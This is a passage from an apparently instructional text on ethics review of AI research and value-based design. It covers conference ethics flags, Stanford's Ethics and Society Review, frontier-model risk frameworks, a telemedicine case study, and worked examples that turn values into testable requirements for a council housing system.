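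NeurIPS relies on volunteers to review papers that do raise ethical concerns. It asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers, with the main review lasting two weeks in July (NeurIPS, 2026). By then, researchers have usually finished most of their experiments.

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, tested whether flags change research at ICLR, another major AI conference, which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. Of the 2,498 flagged submissions they found, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They matched 446 of these to a later public version and compared the two versions to see what the authors had done about the concern.

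| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Changes in the last row included removing people's names from data, obtaining consent and adding safety tests. Nishi and colleagues read 25 cases more closely and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

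The 17 per cent figure has several limitations. In most of the 25 cases, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern. Nishi and colleagues didn't assess whether the flags were justified, so some authors may have been right to change nothing. The sample also leaves out accepted papers and projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. On the other hand, some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. Even so, the results are hard to read as a success for review at publication. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper, and that conferences review ethics at an early stage, before the full paper.

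### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020, Stanford University began reviewing projects at an earlier stage, while researchers were still applying for funding. Its Ethics and Society Review deals with harms to society, which most American universities don't review. Their institutional review boards protect study participants, and under federal rules the boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

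Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers attach a short statement of ethical and social risks to their grant proposal.
2. The funder, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), chooses the proposals it would like to fund on merit.
3. At least two members of a panel from fields such as medicine, philosophy and computer science read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5.
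4. The panel sends comments to everyone and asks the more worrying projects to respond.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and the funder releases the money only after the process ends.

Early applicants to Stanford's Ethics and Society Review tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the panel began to require a plan for reducing it. The review's current instructions, *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, suggest that researchers give a description of each risk, a principle that others in the field should follow, and a commitment in the design of their own project. If the researchers and the panel can't agree, HAI's leaders decide.

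In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six large and 35 small. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond, and eventually supported every project. On 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

In a survey answered by 23 of the 35 small projects, 58 per cent said the review had influenced their design. But in interviews, only four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change, although six others, whose projects had barely started, expected the review to affect their work. One team considered making privacy its main research question. Another researcher said the panel's concerns were about data their team had already collected, so even a review at the grant stage can come too late. Some researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review, which probably makes the results look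 better than they would elsewhere.

One project used technology similar to Maven's. The researchers wanted to analyse images taken from above for sustainability work, and warned that authoritarian governments might use their models for mass surveillance. They argued that the project would add little to the danger because such governments could already collect the data for their own models. They also promised to build models only for sustainability, though this didn't bind anyone who later copied their methods. The panel replied that naming a misuse doesn't prevent it, and questioned whether other data would be more attractive to those governments. But it didn't ask for a response and let the project go ahead.

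The review is still running. Stanford HAI (2024) reports that by November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. Bias came up in 80 per cent of HAI's projects and deliberate misuse in 61 per cent. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals worth up to $75,000 each, still required a one-page statement from applicants and included the review's recommendation among the selection criteria. However, the review covers only people who apply for this funding, and they can take a project the panel dislikes to another funder.

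### Assessing a general-purpose model before and during training

The Stanford panel can guess at likely uses because a proposal usually mentions a field, such as education or cancer care. Developers of general-purpose models often start with what a model could do, then work out who might get hurt. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, sets out a process for the most advanced models. The largest companies also have their own frameworks.

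The first task is to forecast the model's abilities. Developers can train a series of small models and extrapolate, because a language model's error in predicting text falls fairly smoothly as they use more computing power:

error ≈ a × C^(−b) + c

C is the computing power used in training, and developers estimate a, b and c from the small models. The constant c is the error that would remain however much computing power they used. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But developers can't infer from a low prediction error whether a model can help make a biological weapon. For such specific abilities, they depend more on trends across earlier models and on tests during training. Signatories to the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) agree to estimate when they will have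 a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached so far.

The developer also has to describe how an ability could lead to harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework starts from ways a model could contribute to severe harm and works back to the minimum ability the model would need. Under the Code, every signatory must analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each risk could arise.

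Suppose a model becomes good at finding flaws in software. A criminal gets it to help, gives it tools for running code, and uses it to shut down a hospital's records system, so patients miss treatment. The skill at finding flaws is a capability, the tendency to help a criminal is a propensity, and the access to tools is what the Code calls an affordance. It is useful to look at all three because a developer may be able to change one without the others. For example, it could train the model to refuse such requests, or restrict the tools, and still let hospitals use the model to find flaws in their own software.

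Next, the developer sets thresholds for how capable a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it could create unprecedented ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Thresholds that apply during development matter because someone could steal an unreleased model, or the company's staff could misuse it. Setting thresholds before training also helps, because a company that has already spent heavily on a model has a strong reason to decide that it is safe enough.

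The last step is to plan the safeguards. BCLP, a law firm, lists examples from the Code, including filtering the training data, changing the model's behaviour, giving people access in stages, and supplying safety tools to companies that build on the model. Filtering most needs early analysis, because a developer that wants to leave out detailed instructions for growing dangerous viruses has to decide what counts as dangerous before training starts. Leaving out this material may also make the model less useful to vaccine researchers.

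The Code leaves some room to do this work late. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must run the full process whenever they make a major deployment decision, such as releasing a model in the EU. They must identify the risks, estimate their likelihood and severity, and decide whether the result is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the process. The chapter also describes model evaluations as integral throughout a model's life. But a company that treated release as the only deadline could choose all its training data before considering the risks.

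### Analysis by use and analysis by capability

Value-based Engineering is an example of analysis by use. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) argue in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* that a team must understand where and how people will use a system before developing it. For a telemedicine start-up, this approach produced a list of 20 stakeholders. The list included students who might want a sick note on exam days. It also included young doctors who didn't yet have the reputation to get a good rating, a group that testing a language model's capabilities would not identify.

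Analysis by capability tends to treat the people at risk as one large group. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threshold makes sense in a policy about catastrophes, but it excludes much smaller harms, such as a family wrongly made to wait six months for a flat.

If the council's supplier builds the housing system on a general-purpose model, the council would analyse the system's use and the model's developer would analyse the model's capabilities. The table shows how each would probably deal with four harms.

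| Harm | Council's analysis by use | Developer's analysis by capability |
|---|---|---|
| A frightened applicant leaves a question blank and gets a low score | Can find it by studying the form and talking to a charity | Misses it, because the developer has never seen the form |
| A criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital | Has no reason to look for it | Looks for it directly |
| The model misunderstands a dialect, and hundreds of organisations use it | May notice the local errors but not the combined effect | May miss it, because the problem is something the model can't do |
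| Workers suffer psychological harm from labelling abusive training data | May never hear about the workers | Misses it, because the harm comes before the model has any capabilities |

The first two harms are a good reason to do both analyses, since each finds what the other overlooks. Together they may still miss the other two. Many everyday harms come from a model's weaknesses, and a search for dangerous abilities isn't designed to find those. The Code's wider category of risks to fundamental rights could cover the dialect problem if the effects were large enough, but a developer would first have to think of it. The council could help by asking which dialects the developer has tested and by reporting the errors it sees. Somebody has to look at how the developer made the model, as well as what the model does, to notice the labellers.

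Stanford's experience also shows that the distinction isn't absolute. Its reviewers think it is more productive to examine a technology in a particular setting than on its own. They once worried that insurers might use a tool for diagnosing cancer to refuse claims, a risk that has little to do with how well the tool detects tumours. But they also consider misuse far outside the researchers' field, as they did with surveillance.

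### Is early review too speculative?

Some researchers object that reviewing basic research means guessing how it will be used. A new method could have many uses, most of them harmless, and a panel that imagines the worst one may discourage work that would have done a lot of good. One engineer told Bernstein and colleagues that ethical concerns about a technology's effects make research on it more important, because the technology is coming anyway and someone should study the problems. Another worried that reviewers would start to trade scientific merit against social benefit. Review could also penalise candour if researchers who describe a possible misuse get more questions than those who keep quiet.

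The review also takes time. One researcher who went through several rounds at Stanford called part of it "busy work", because the questions weren't going to change the design. Nearly all the interviewees said a more demanding process would discourage them. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that staff or junior researchers could screen out about half the proposals before they reach the professors on the panel, since many pose little risk to society.

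These objections apply most strongly to theory. An author who proves that an optimisation method converges faster can say almost nothing useful about who will gain or lose from it. It is therefore understandable that a quarter of the theory papers at NeurIPS opted out, and perhaps surprising that more didn't.

A team choosing what to train can sometimes foresee misuse from what the model will predict. Another Stanford project planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised that someone could use the same predictions to find poisons. They could see this without guessing at distant uses, because a model that ranks chemicals by toxicity identifies the most toxic as well as the least. The researchers promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel pressed them to do more.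 They consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel, which began work on a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

Decisions about release are also specific. A laboratory that has trained a model to find people in aerial video may not know who will download it, but it knows what the model detects and how accurately. It can publish the model's weights, give access only to people who accept certain conditions, or publish only the method. For models with a high risk of misuse, NeurIPS already asks authors to add safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept.

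The argument from the aerial-imaging project, that others could do the same thing anyway, should be checked in these cases. It may be correct for a government with its own satellites and engineers but wrong for a small police force that can easily download a model it could never have trained. A team can check by asking who lacks the ability today and would gain it from the release. If every laboratory relies on the argument without checking it, their releases can together make surveillance much cheaper, even though each adds only a little.

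## How do the findings become value norms and design requirements?

Suppose the council's team has found that frightened applicants leave the question about violence blank. The engineers now know about the problem but not what to build. Somebody has to decide which value is at stake, what the housing system must do to respect it, and how a tester could check that the system does it. Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, arranged these decisions in a hierarchy in 2013, and Value-based Engineering turns them into a procedure that a company can follow.

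### The hierarchy of values, norms and requirements

The hierarchy has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Van de Poel distinguishes two kinds of work in moving down it, conceptualising and specifying. A team conceptualises a value when it decides what the value means in general, for example by defining privacy as secrecy or as control. Specifying a value means working out what it requires of one product in one setting, so the team has to know that setting well.

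Delft Design for Values (2018) mentions the design of chicken farms as an example. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that hens should have enough living space. EU rules from 1999 turned this norm into minimums of 550 square centimetres per hen in older cages and 750 in newer ones with nests and perches. Officials had to decide which of a hen's needs mattered, how much space those needs take up, and how much cost to impose on farmers, because such figures can't be worked out from the meaning of "welfare".

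*How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the European digital farming project IoF2020, describes the relation between values, norms and requirements as "not deductive". In its example, the value is autonomy, one norm is not to steer users' decisions, and the requirements include always showing users the available options with their pros and cons. A system could meet these requirements and still steer people, for instance by always putting the most profitable option first. A team therefore has to check whether the requirements fulfil the norm, as well as whether the system meets them.

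Some published examples leave out the difficult decisions. The World Economic Forum's *AI Value Alignment* (2024) gives a credit-scoring example that goes from fairness to non-discrimination, and then to diverse training data, bias audits and measures such as the disparate impact ratio. "Non-discrimination" is hardly more specific than "fairness", and two testers could disagree about whether a dataset is diverse. The ratio can be checked, because it divides one group's success rate by another's. If 12 per cent of disabled applicants got a flat and 16 per cent of other applicants did, the ratio would be 0.75. The World Economic Forum asks what level of bias is acceptable but doesn't answer. For the council, even a ratio of 1 could be unfair, since disabled applicants may be in greater need on average.

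The table shows how the council might get from equality to a requirement for blank answers. At each level the team could reasonably have decided something else.

| Level | The council's decision | Another defensible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of equality | People in equal need have an equal chance of a flat | People who give equal answers get equal scores |
| Value norm | A missing answer must not lower an applicant's chances | Every applicant must get help with the form |
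| Design requirement | The software gives no score if a key answer is missing, and a caseworker reads the file | The software assumes a typical answer |
| Threshold | The caseworker reads it within two working days | The caseworker reads it within ten |

The decision in the first row matters most. If equality means equal scores for equal answers, the software may treat every blank as a "no", because it treats everyone who leaves a blank alike. An engineer given only the word "equality" could build that system in good faith.

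A team can also work upwards by taking an existing requirement and asking what it is for, as Van de Poel suggests. Suppose the council's plan allows caseworkers to choose only from the ten highest-scoring households. A manager might explain that this stops caseworkers from favouring people they know. The team could then protect the same value by letting caseworkers choose any household but making them record a reason. If nobody can say what a requirement is for, the team can probably drop it.

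Teams may also find it more natural to work upwards from harms. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) asked 18 designers to pick one human value and spend 20 minutes sketching an AI product around it, with AI's help. The designers were better at recognising possible harms than at describing how the product would fulfil the value. The exercise was short and the group small, but the result suggests that a team stuck on "What does dignity require?" could ask what an undignified version of the system would do.

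### Describing the context and eliciting values

Value-based Engineering begins with the setting in which a system will be used, because a rule that sounds good in general can cause harm in some settings. Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of a household robot designed always to tell the truth. When an oppressive regime's police come to the door, the robot tells them where a dissident is hiding.

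They tested the method on an Austrian telemedicine start-up that they call TM. Patients would fill in an online form and talk by video to one of TM's general practitioners, who could diagnose them, write a prescription or sick note, or refer them to a specialist. TM's main selling point was a database of recommended specialists. To build it, the company would ask doctors around the country which colleagues they would go to themselves. TM also hoped to eventually train an AI diagnosis tool on patients' data.

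*A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering* (Spiekermann, Winkler and Bednar, 2019) describes how the analysts prepared by assuming that TM would succeed and that the specialists it recommended would get 30 to 40 per cent of their business from it. They also assumed that more than 10 per cent of patients wouldn't speak German well enough for a consultation. Imagining success is useful because some harms appear only when a service is large. For example, doctors may fight over recommendations that bring in a third of their income, but they have little reason to do so when the website is tiny.

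The analysts also listed TM's outside suppliers and estimated how much control TM had over each. TM planned to audit the company that hosted its patient records. Video-chat providers offered only standard contracts, so the analysts rated TM's control over the video consultations as low.

Next, stakeholder representatives answer questions from the same three ethical theories that Bednar and Spiekermann's students used, and name the value behind each effect they describe. (*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) also favours using several theories.) Because these three theories come from the Western canon, the method adds a fourth question from a philosophical tradition of the region where people will use the system. The telemedicine study left this question out.

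TM's business plan had named 12 values, including efficiency, convenience, flexibility, health, privacy and profit. The ethical questions produced 253 positive and 214 negative value effects. For example, shy patients could discuss an embarrassing problem from home, but patients might also lie to get sick notes, doctors might recommend friends or take money for a recommendation, and people used to instant appointments might become less patient.

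Spiekermann and Winkler attribute these effects to "stakeholder representatives". According to the 2019 paper, these were 18 pairs of master's students who imagined the different roles. They were apparently the same 18 teams whose telemedicine ideas Bednar and Spiekermann counted in their experiment. No uninsured patient or overlooked specialist took part. The 467 effects therefore show how much a business plan can leave out, but not what TM's real stakeholders cared about most.

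### Fourteen core values and two possible services

Designing for 467 separate effects is impractical, so a "value expert", someone who understands both ethics and technology, groups them under core values. A core value is one that comes up repeatedly and seems central to the system. Its value qualities are the more specific things that strengthen or weaken it. For example, control over health data, data security and anonymity were all qualities of privacy. Sometimes the expert has to infer the value from a remark. When a participant worried that patients would lie on video to get a sick note and that nobody would hold them to account, the expert recorded honesty and accountability as values.

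The analysts reduced the students' answers to 93 distinct values and then to 14 core values: trust, equality, efficiency, privacy, honesty, accuracy, knowledge, comfort, reliability, help, fairness, patience, safety and empathy. They left out health, the value that came up most often, because all the others contributed to it.

The core values were chosen largely by counting mentions. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that this can hide an important value that few people bring up. For instance, a group of insured people might mention the problems of the uninsured only once. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore tell the expert to use judgement and then check the result with the stakeholder representatives.

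The company's leaders then rank the core values. They consider how each value fits the business, whether they would want it to become a universal principle, and whether they would endorse it publicly. They also check the ranking against laws, human rights agreements and the company's own principles. Stakeholder representatives should broadly support the result, although people disagree about how to rank values.

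In TM's case, the analysts spread the 14 clusters on a table and rearranged them with the chief executive. Putting knowledge first would have produced a quite different service from putting equality first.

| | Knowledge first | Equality first |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Doctors help each other with difficult cases | Any patient can find a good specialist |
| TM's role | A secure network for doctors | A simple help desk for patients |
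| Patient data | Doctors store and share it | TM keeps as little as possible |
| Specialist database | Grows out of the doctors' cooperation | Comes from doctors' recommendations |
| What it depends on | Skilled specialists who want to take part | Specialists whom poor and uninsured patients can afford |

The 2019 paper also describes a third option that prioritized comfort. Patients would have turned to TM first at any hour, with the risk that some would come to depend on constant care.

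The analysts recommended putting knowledge first because they thought a network in which doctors learned from each other would win the medical profession's lasting support and improve care in rural areas. The chief executive put equality first instead, because he wanted everyone to have access to a good specialist. He said making money was not his highest priority, and he ranked fairness, empathy and efficiency near the bottom. The analysts then moved privacy above trust because EU data protection law gives health data special protection.

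The analysts also warned him that ranking doctors could make them competitive and distrustful, and that this could undermine the business. By then the project was a year old. He spent another year in talks with doctors' associations, which eventually declined to cooperate, and he gave up ranking altogether.

The case is good evidence that the ranking of values can change the product, but weaker evidence that the analysts' ranking was the right one. There is some support for their advice, because the fairness cluster, which he had ranked low, included the concern that insincere recommendations would exclude good specialists, and doctors had obvious reasons to care about that. But the account comes from the analysts themselves, and they don't report why the associations declined. Nobody tried the knowledge-first service, which needed doctors' cooperation even more.

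### Requirements, the value register and two design paths

Before writing requirements, the value expert compares each core value with the law and the research literature, because participants may have missed part of what the value covers. The students thought of privacy as control, security and anonymity, but EU law also gives people a right to take their data elsewhere.

The team then writes what Spiekermann and Winkler call ethical value quality requirements. For informed consent, these might include a description users can understand, a voluntary choice, an easy way to refuse, and some protection against agreeing to something they don't understand. They are closer to van de Poel's norms than to design requirements, because nobody can yet check whether a description is understandable.

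That is why Spiekermann and Winkler recommend a minimum threshold for each one. Without thresholds, they say, many companies meet the demand for consent with long legal texts and with pop-ups that cover half the screen until people agree. A better requirement might be that at least 90 per cent of test users can correctly say who will see their data.

The team records the results in a value register and numbers each chain from core value to value quality to requirement. If equality is 1 and the inclusion of patients is 1.1, the requirements under it are 1.1.1, 1.1.2 and so on. An engineer who wants to delete requirement 1.1.2 can then see whom it protects. The register also lists who took part, what they disagreed about, which executives signed the ranking, and which engineers accepted the remaining risks. Keeping the register takes time, but so does reconstructing a decision later. Spiekermann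 and Winkler point out that Volkswagen needed months to establish who had decided to install software that falsified its cars' emissions readings.

Many requirements need no software. None of the five equality requirements that Spiekermann and Winkler give as examples was technical. To help uninsured patients, TM first had to persuade specialists to treat them for an affordable fee. For requirements that affect the software, the team chooses between two design paths.

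**The low-risk path** fits into ordinary development. The team asks what could prevent the system from meeting each requirement, builds prototypes, tries the best one in a small market and collects feedback. It also writes personas, or imaginary profiles, for both users and indirect stakeholders. A persona for a doctor who recommends colleagues might lead TM to ask whether such doctors would want to stay anonymous.

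**The high-risk path** is for values that the law protects and cases where a failure could plausibly harm someone's life or health. The team asks what would happen to each stakeholder if the system didn't meet a requirement, and uses the answer to decide how much protection that requirement needs. The team then lists the threats and chooses a control for each one. Security engineers sometimes calculate how probable a threat is, but Spiekermann and Winkler ask only whether human and social threats are realistic. This path can be expensive, because the company may have to rebuild existing software from scratch. The analysts recommended a full risk assessment for TM's privacy and security requirements.

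### One risk, from a value to a test

One risk to equality was that TM's doctors might take less care with uninsured patients. A doctor might see "no insurance" on the screen, assume the patient can't pay for a specialist, and not mention one. If the patient has a serious kidney disease, the delay could do lasting damage. Spiekermann and Winkler suggest not showing doctors a patient's insurance status. They give no numerical threshold or test for this, so the ones below are illustrative.

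| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Value | Equality |
| Value quality | Including patients whatever their insurance status |
| Value norm | A patient's insurance status must not affect the doctor's advice |
| Design requirement | The doctor can't see the insurance status before deciding on a referral |
| Threshold | The status appears on none of the doctor's screens, and referral rates differ by at most 5 percentage points |
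| Test | A tester checks every screen, and TM compares insured and uninsured patients who have the same complaint |

A tester could check the screens in an afternoon, but the referral rates are more difficult. Suppose doctors refer about 80 per cent of insured patients with this complaint. With n patients in each group, the margin of error for the difference between the two rates is about:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n)

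With 100 patients in each group, this comes to 11 percentage points. TM could find identical rates in its sample and still be unable to rule out a gap twice as large as the one it allows. It would need about 500 patients in each group to reduce the margin to 5 points. A start-up that could afford only five people would be unlikely to see 500 uninsured patients with the same complaint before launch. It could start by giving doctors written cases that describe the same symptoms with and without hints that the patient is poor, and compare real referrals later. Planning the test at the same time as the threshold is worthwhile because the register may otherwise contain a promise that nobody can check.

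Passing both tests still wouldn't guarantee equality. If doctors refer everyone to the same specialists, and those specialists charge €300 a visit, uninsured patients will get equal advice that they can't use. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, note that norms may fail to promote the values they serve, so somebody has to keep assessing the norms. TM could have the software first remove specialists the patient can't afford, without telling the doctor why. It would then also need to require that some good specialists always remain on the list, so it would again have to persuade specialists to take part.

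### Scoring a set of norms

Some researchers have tried to calculate how well norms serve a value. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) treats the world as a set of states, with actions that move it from one state to another. Each move is a transition, and a series of transitions is a path. A norm changes where the transitions lead. In the paper's example, a person paid a salary normally gains the full amount, but under a 20 per cent income tax gains only 80 per cent of it.

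A number between −1 and 1 expresses how much better or worse each new state is for a given value. The score for a norm is the average of these numbers over every transition on every path that is possible under the norm:

A(n, v) = Σₚ Σᵢ Prefᵥ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) / Σₚ L(p)

Here n is the norm, v is the value, p is a path, and L(p) is the number of transitions on it. The states before and after transition i are sᵢ₋₁ and sᵢ, and Prefᵥ is how much a particular person prefers the later state with respect to v. A positive score means the norm tends to promote the value. The team compares two norms by subtracting one score from the other. The same method works for several norms applied together.

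The council could use it to compare two norms for blank answers. Suppose the value is applicants' safety, and the team rates from 0 to 1 how well each state satisfies it. For a woman who has just applied, the current state is rated 0.4, being overlooked 0.2, having a caseworker read her file 0.5, and living in a safe flat 1. The preference for each transition is the later state's rating minus the earlier one's.

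| Norm | Path | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| A blank counts as "no" | Applied → overlooked → still overlooked | −0.2, 0 |
| A blank counts as "no" | Applied → overlooked → safe flat after a complaint | −0.2, +0.8 |
| A caseworker reads the file | Applied → file read → safe flat | +0.1, +0.5 |
| A caseworker reads the file | Applied → file read → back in the queue | +0.1, −0.1 |

Counting a blank as "no" scores (−0.2 + 0 − 0.2 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.10. Having a caseworker read the file scores (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.1) / 4 = 0.15. The second norm scores 0.05 higher, but the first norm's positive score suggests that it also promotes safety, which seems wrong.

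This is because the formula gives every path equal weight. If only one overlooked applicant in ten gets a flat by complaining, the first norm's score becomes 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.3 = −0.06. If eight in ten applicants whose files a caseworker reads get a flat, the second norm scores 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.24. The gap between the norms is then 0.30, six times as large as before. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that real paths aren't equally likely and suggest weighting them by their probabilities where those are known, but the council would have to guess them before launch.

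The score also depends on who does the rating, as Sierra and colleagues say. A housing manager might rate being overlooked at 0.4, the same as having just applied, because nothing has changed for the department. With equal weights, both norms would then score 0.15. The applicant would probably disagree, and the formula can't be used to decide which of them is right.

The method evaluates norms only by the states they lead to, and in this example mainly by the final state. Both paths that end in a safe flat add up to 0.6, although the woman was overlooked for months on one of them. Sierra and colleagues suggest that later versions could account for such fluctuations along a path.

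In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) apply a similar score to a self-driving car. "Always drive slowly" scores 0 for safety because the car starts safe and stays safe, while "drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. The ranking is sensible, but 0 is a strange score for a norm that prevents accidents. The formula measures improvement, so a norm that preserves something good looks useful only when compared with a worse one. Barez and Torr say that nobody has yet tested their version in practice and that it leaves out uncertainty about people's preferences.

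Large systems have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues propose sampling some at random. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra use a computer to search for norms that serve a value well, and they calculate how much each norm contributes. The search could find combinations that a team wouldn't think of, but it may recommend sending letters if the model has no state for "her partner finds the letter".

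An average can also hide a serious wrong to one person behind small gains for many others. Sileno and Zurek avoid this by treating norms and values differently. A system either complies with a norm or breaks it, but it can promote a value to a greater or lesser degree. They first rule out every action that breaks a norm and then choose the best of the rest:

a* = the action a with the highest v(s, a), among the actions acceptable in state s

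The council could likewise rule out any design that lowers an applicant's chances because of a blank answer, and use scores only to compare the rest. At the planning stage, scores are probably not useful for more than this. They are still worth calculating because the team has to write down its assumptions and can see which ones change the result.

### When to decide not to build

Value-based Engineering requires companies to consider abandoning an investment on ethical grounds. Spiekermann and Winkler don't give a formula for when to abandon one, but their case and the hierarchy suggest some good reasons.

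The clearest sign of an unresolved conflict between norms is that no available design meets all the thresholds. Sileno and Zurek's model treats a state in which no action is acceptable in the same way. For example, the council may find that a third of applicants leave a key answer blank, and that it can't employ enough caseworkers to read those files within the two-day limit. It can look for another design, admit that it is willing to accept more risk, or stop, but it shouldn't quietly extend the limit to sixty days.

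A harm may also come from a system's purpose rather than a detail of its design. TM could hide patients' insurance status with a small change to the screen, but it couldn't rank doctors without leaving some out. And if the ranking brought in a third of a specialist's income, some doctors would have a strong reason to manipulate it. When every proposed fix leaves the main cause of harm in place, the team should question the system's purpose.

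The analysts also excluded value qualities from TM's requirements when the company couldn't influence them. This makes sense for a list of things to build, but the related harms can still happen, so the team has to count them when it decides whether to go ahead. If TM had found no video provider that protected patients' consultations, writing "secure video" in the register wouldn't have made those consultations secure.

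Companies can also set limits that no benefit may override. The World Economic Forum calls these red lines and gives the example of an AI system that, without human oversight, makes decisions that could hurt people. A red line is useful only if it is specific enough for a team to notice when they are about to cross it. The council might decide that no one will lose their place on the waiting list through an automated decision. Spiekermann and Winkler suggest a simpler warning sign, which is that nobody wants to put their name to a choice in the register.

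Where no red line is involved, the team should compare the system with what would happen without it. If the council rejects the scores, its caseworkers will go on reading files, and in the earlier example they had wrongly passed over 4 of 200 applicants. A system that wrongly passed over fewer people, and whose errors didn't fall mainly on frightened applicants, could be worth building even though it would still harm some people.

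The team should make this comparison before the company commits itself. Spiekermann and Winkler think their method works best early, while the founders are still open to changing their plans, but TM's chief executive heard the warning about doctors only after a year's work. A team can also stop part of a project and keep the rest. TM dropped its ranking, and the council could drop the scores but keep the online form, with a safer way for applicants to ask for help.

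## Who decides when stakeholders' values conflict?

The council's auditors might want the software to check every report of violence at home against police records. They would argue that this makes the scores more accurate, because some people may invent a violent partner to get a flat sooner. The domestic-violence charity would object that many women never call the police, and that some would stop applying if they thought the council might contact the police. Accuracy and safety are both worth protecting, so identifying these values doesn't settle the disagreement. Someone has to decide whether to include the check, and the side that loses will want to know the reasons.

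### Four ways to settle a conflict

One approach treats certain rights as fixed limits. Spiekermann and Winkler describe law and international human rights agreements as the outermost boundary within which a company may rank its values. This protects people who are few, poor or unpopular, because the council can't sacrifice them for a larger benefit to everyone else. The main objection is that many rights aren't absolute. European human rights law lets a public authority interfere with someone's privacy when necessary and proportionate, so the council would still have to weigh the police check's intrusion on privacy against its benefits. Two people's rights can also conflict, as when protecting one applicant's privacy makes it harder to give another a fair chance of a flat.

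Designers who use Value Sensitive Design usually try to balance the values and keep all of them intact. For example, the council could check police records only if an applicant agrees, and otherwise accept a letter from a doctor or the charity. Balancing often works because people disagree about a feature more than about the values behind it. The auditors don't want to frighten anyone, and the charity doesn't want false claims to push its clients down the list. But sometimes no design can keep every value intact. If the charity takes three months to write a letter, some women will have to choose between the police check and a lower score. An instruction to balance accuracy and safety gives the council no way to work out how many such women are too many, so whoever does the balancing decides that, perhaps without noticing.

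Value-based Engineering ranks the values instead. It borrows from the German philosopher Max Scheler, who argued about a century ago that values have a natural order and that people become aware of them through feeling. For Scheler, a value ranks higher if it is more lasting, deeper and less divisible, if it depends less on the particular thing that carries it, and if it is worth having for its own sake. Spiekermann and Winkler apply these criteria to the telemedicine start-up's database of specialists, which would make referrals more efficient but could damage doctors' respect for each other. They put respect first because, unlike efficiency, it is worth having for its own sake.

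Scheler's ranking is a useful warning against giving up something important for something easy to measure. It is less useful when people disagree about the order, because nobody can check whether someone has felt the order correctly. A value's rank may also depend on the situation. Speed seems to rank low, as a kind of efficiency, but when the applicant is in danger, the council keeps her safe by deciding quickly. Spiekermann and Winkler seem to recognise that the hierarchy won't settle everything, since they tell executives not to impose a ranking by "brute force".

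Researchers in Value Sensitive Design also developed a method called "value dams and flows". Designers drop any feature that even a few stakeholders strongly oppose (a dam) and try to include features that many stakeholders want (flows). Suppose the council asks 200 applicants about the police check, and 150 like the idea but 12 say they would withdraw their applications. Those 12 are enough to make the check a dam. The method's main strength is that it considers how strongly people feel, so a mild preference among the majority can't outweigh a serious harm to a few.

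The objection is that it gives any determined minority a veto. Applicants who had invented a violent partner would also strongly oppose the police check, and hostel owners might oppose anything that gets families into flats sooner. The designers also have to decide how many objections are enough, whether 12 or two. The women with the most to fear may not answer a council survey.

A sensible council would probably use several of these methods. It could rule out designs that violate a right, look for one that both sides can accept, and then treat a strong objection as decisive only if the objectors would be seriously harmed. The voluntary check might pass these tests, but a compulsory one probably wouldn't. If more than one acceptable design remains and different groups prefer different ones, it seems natural to vote.

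### When a vote goes in circles

Suppose the council can afford to improve only one thing about its system, and asks three groups to rank explainability, speed and accuracy. Each group has one vote.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Explainability | Speed | Accuracy |
| Caseworkers | Speed | Accuracy | Explainability |
| Auditors | Accuracy | Explainability | Speed |

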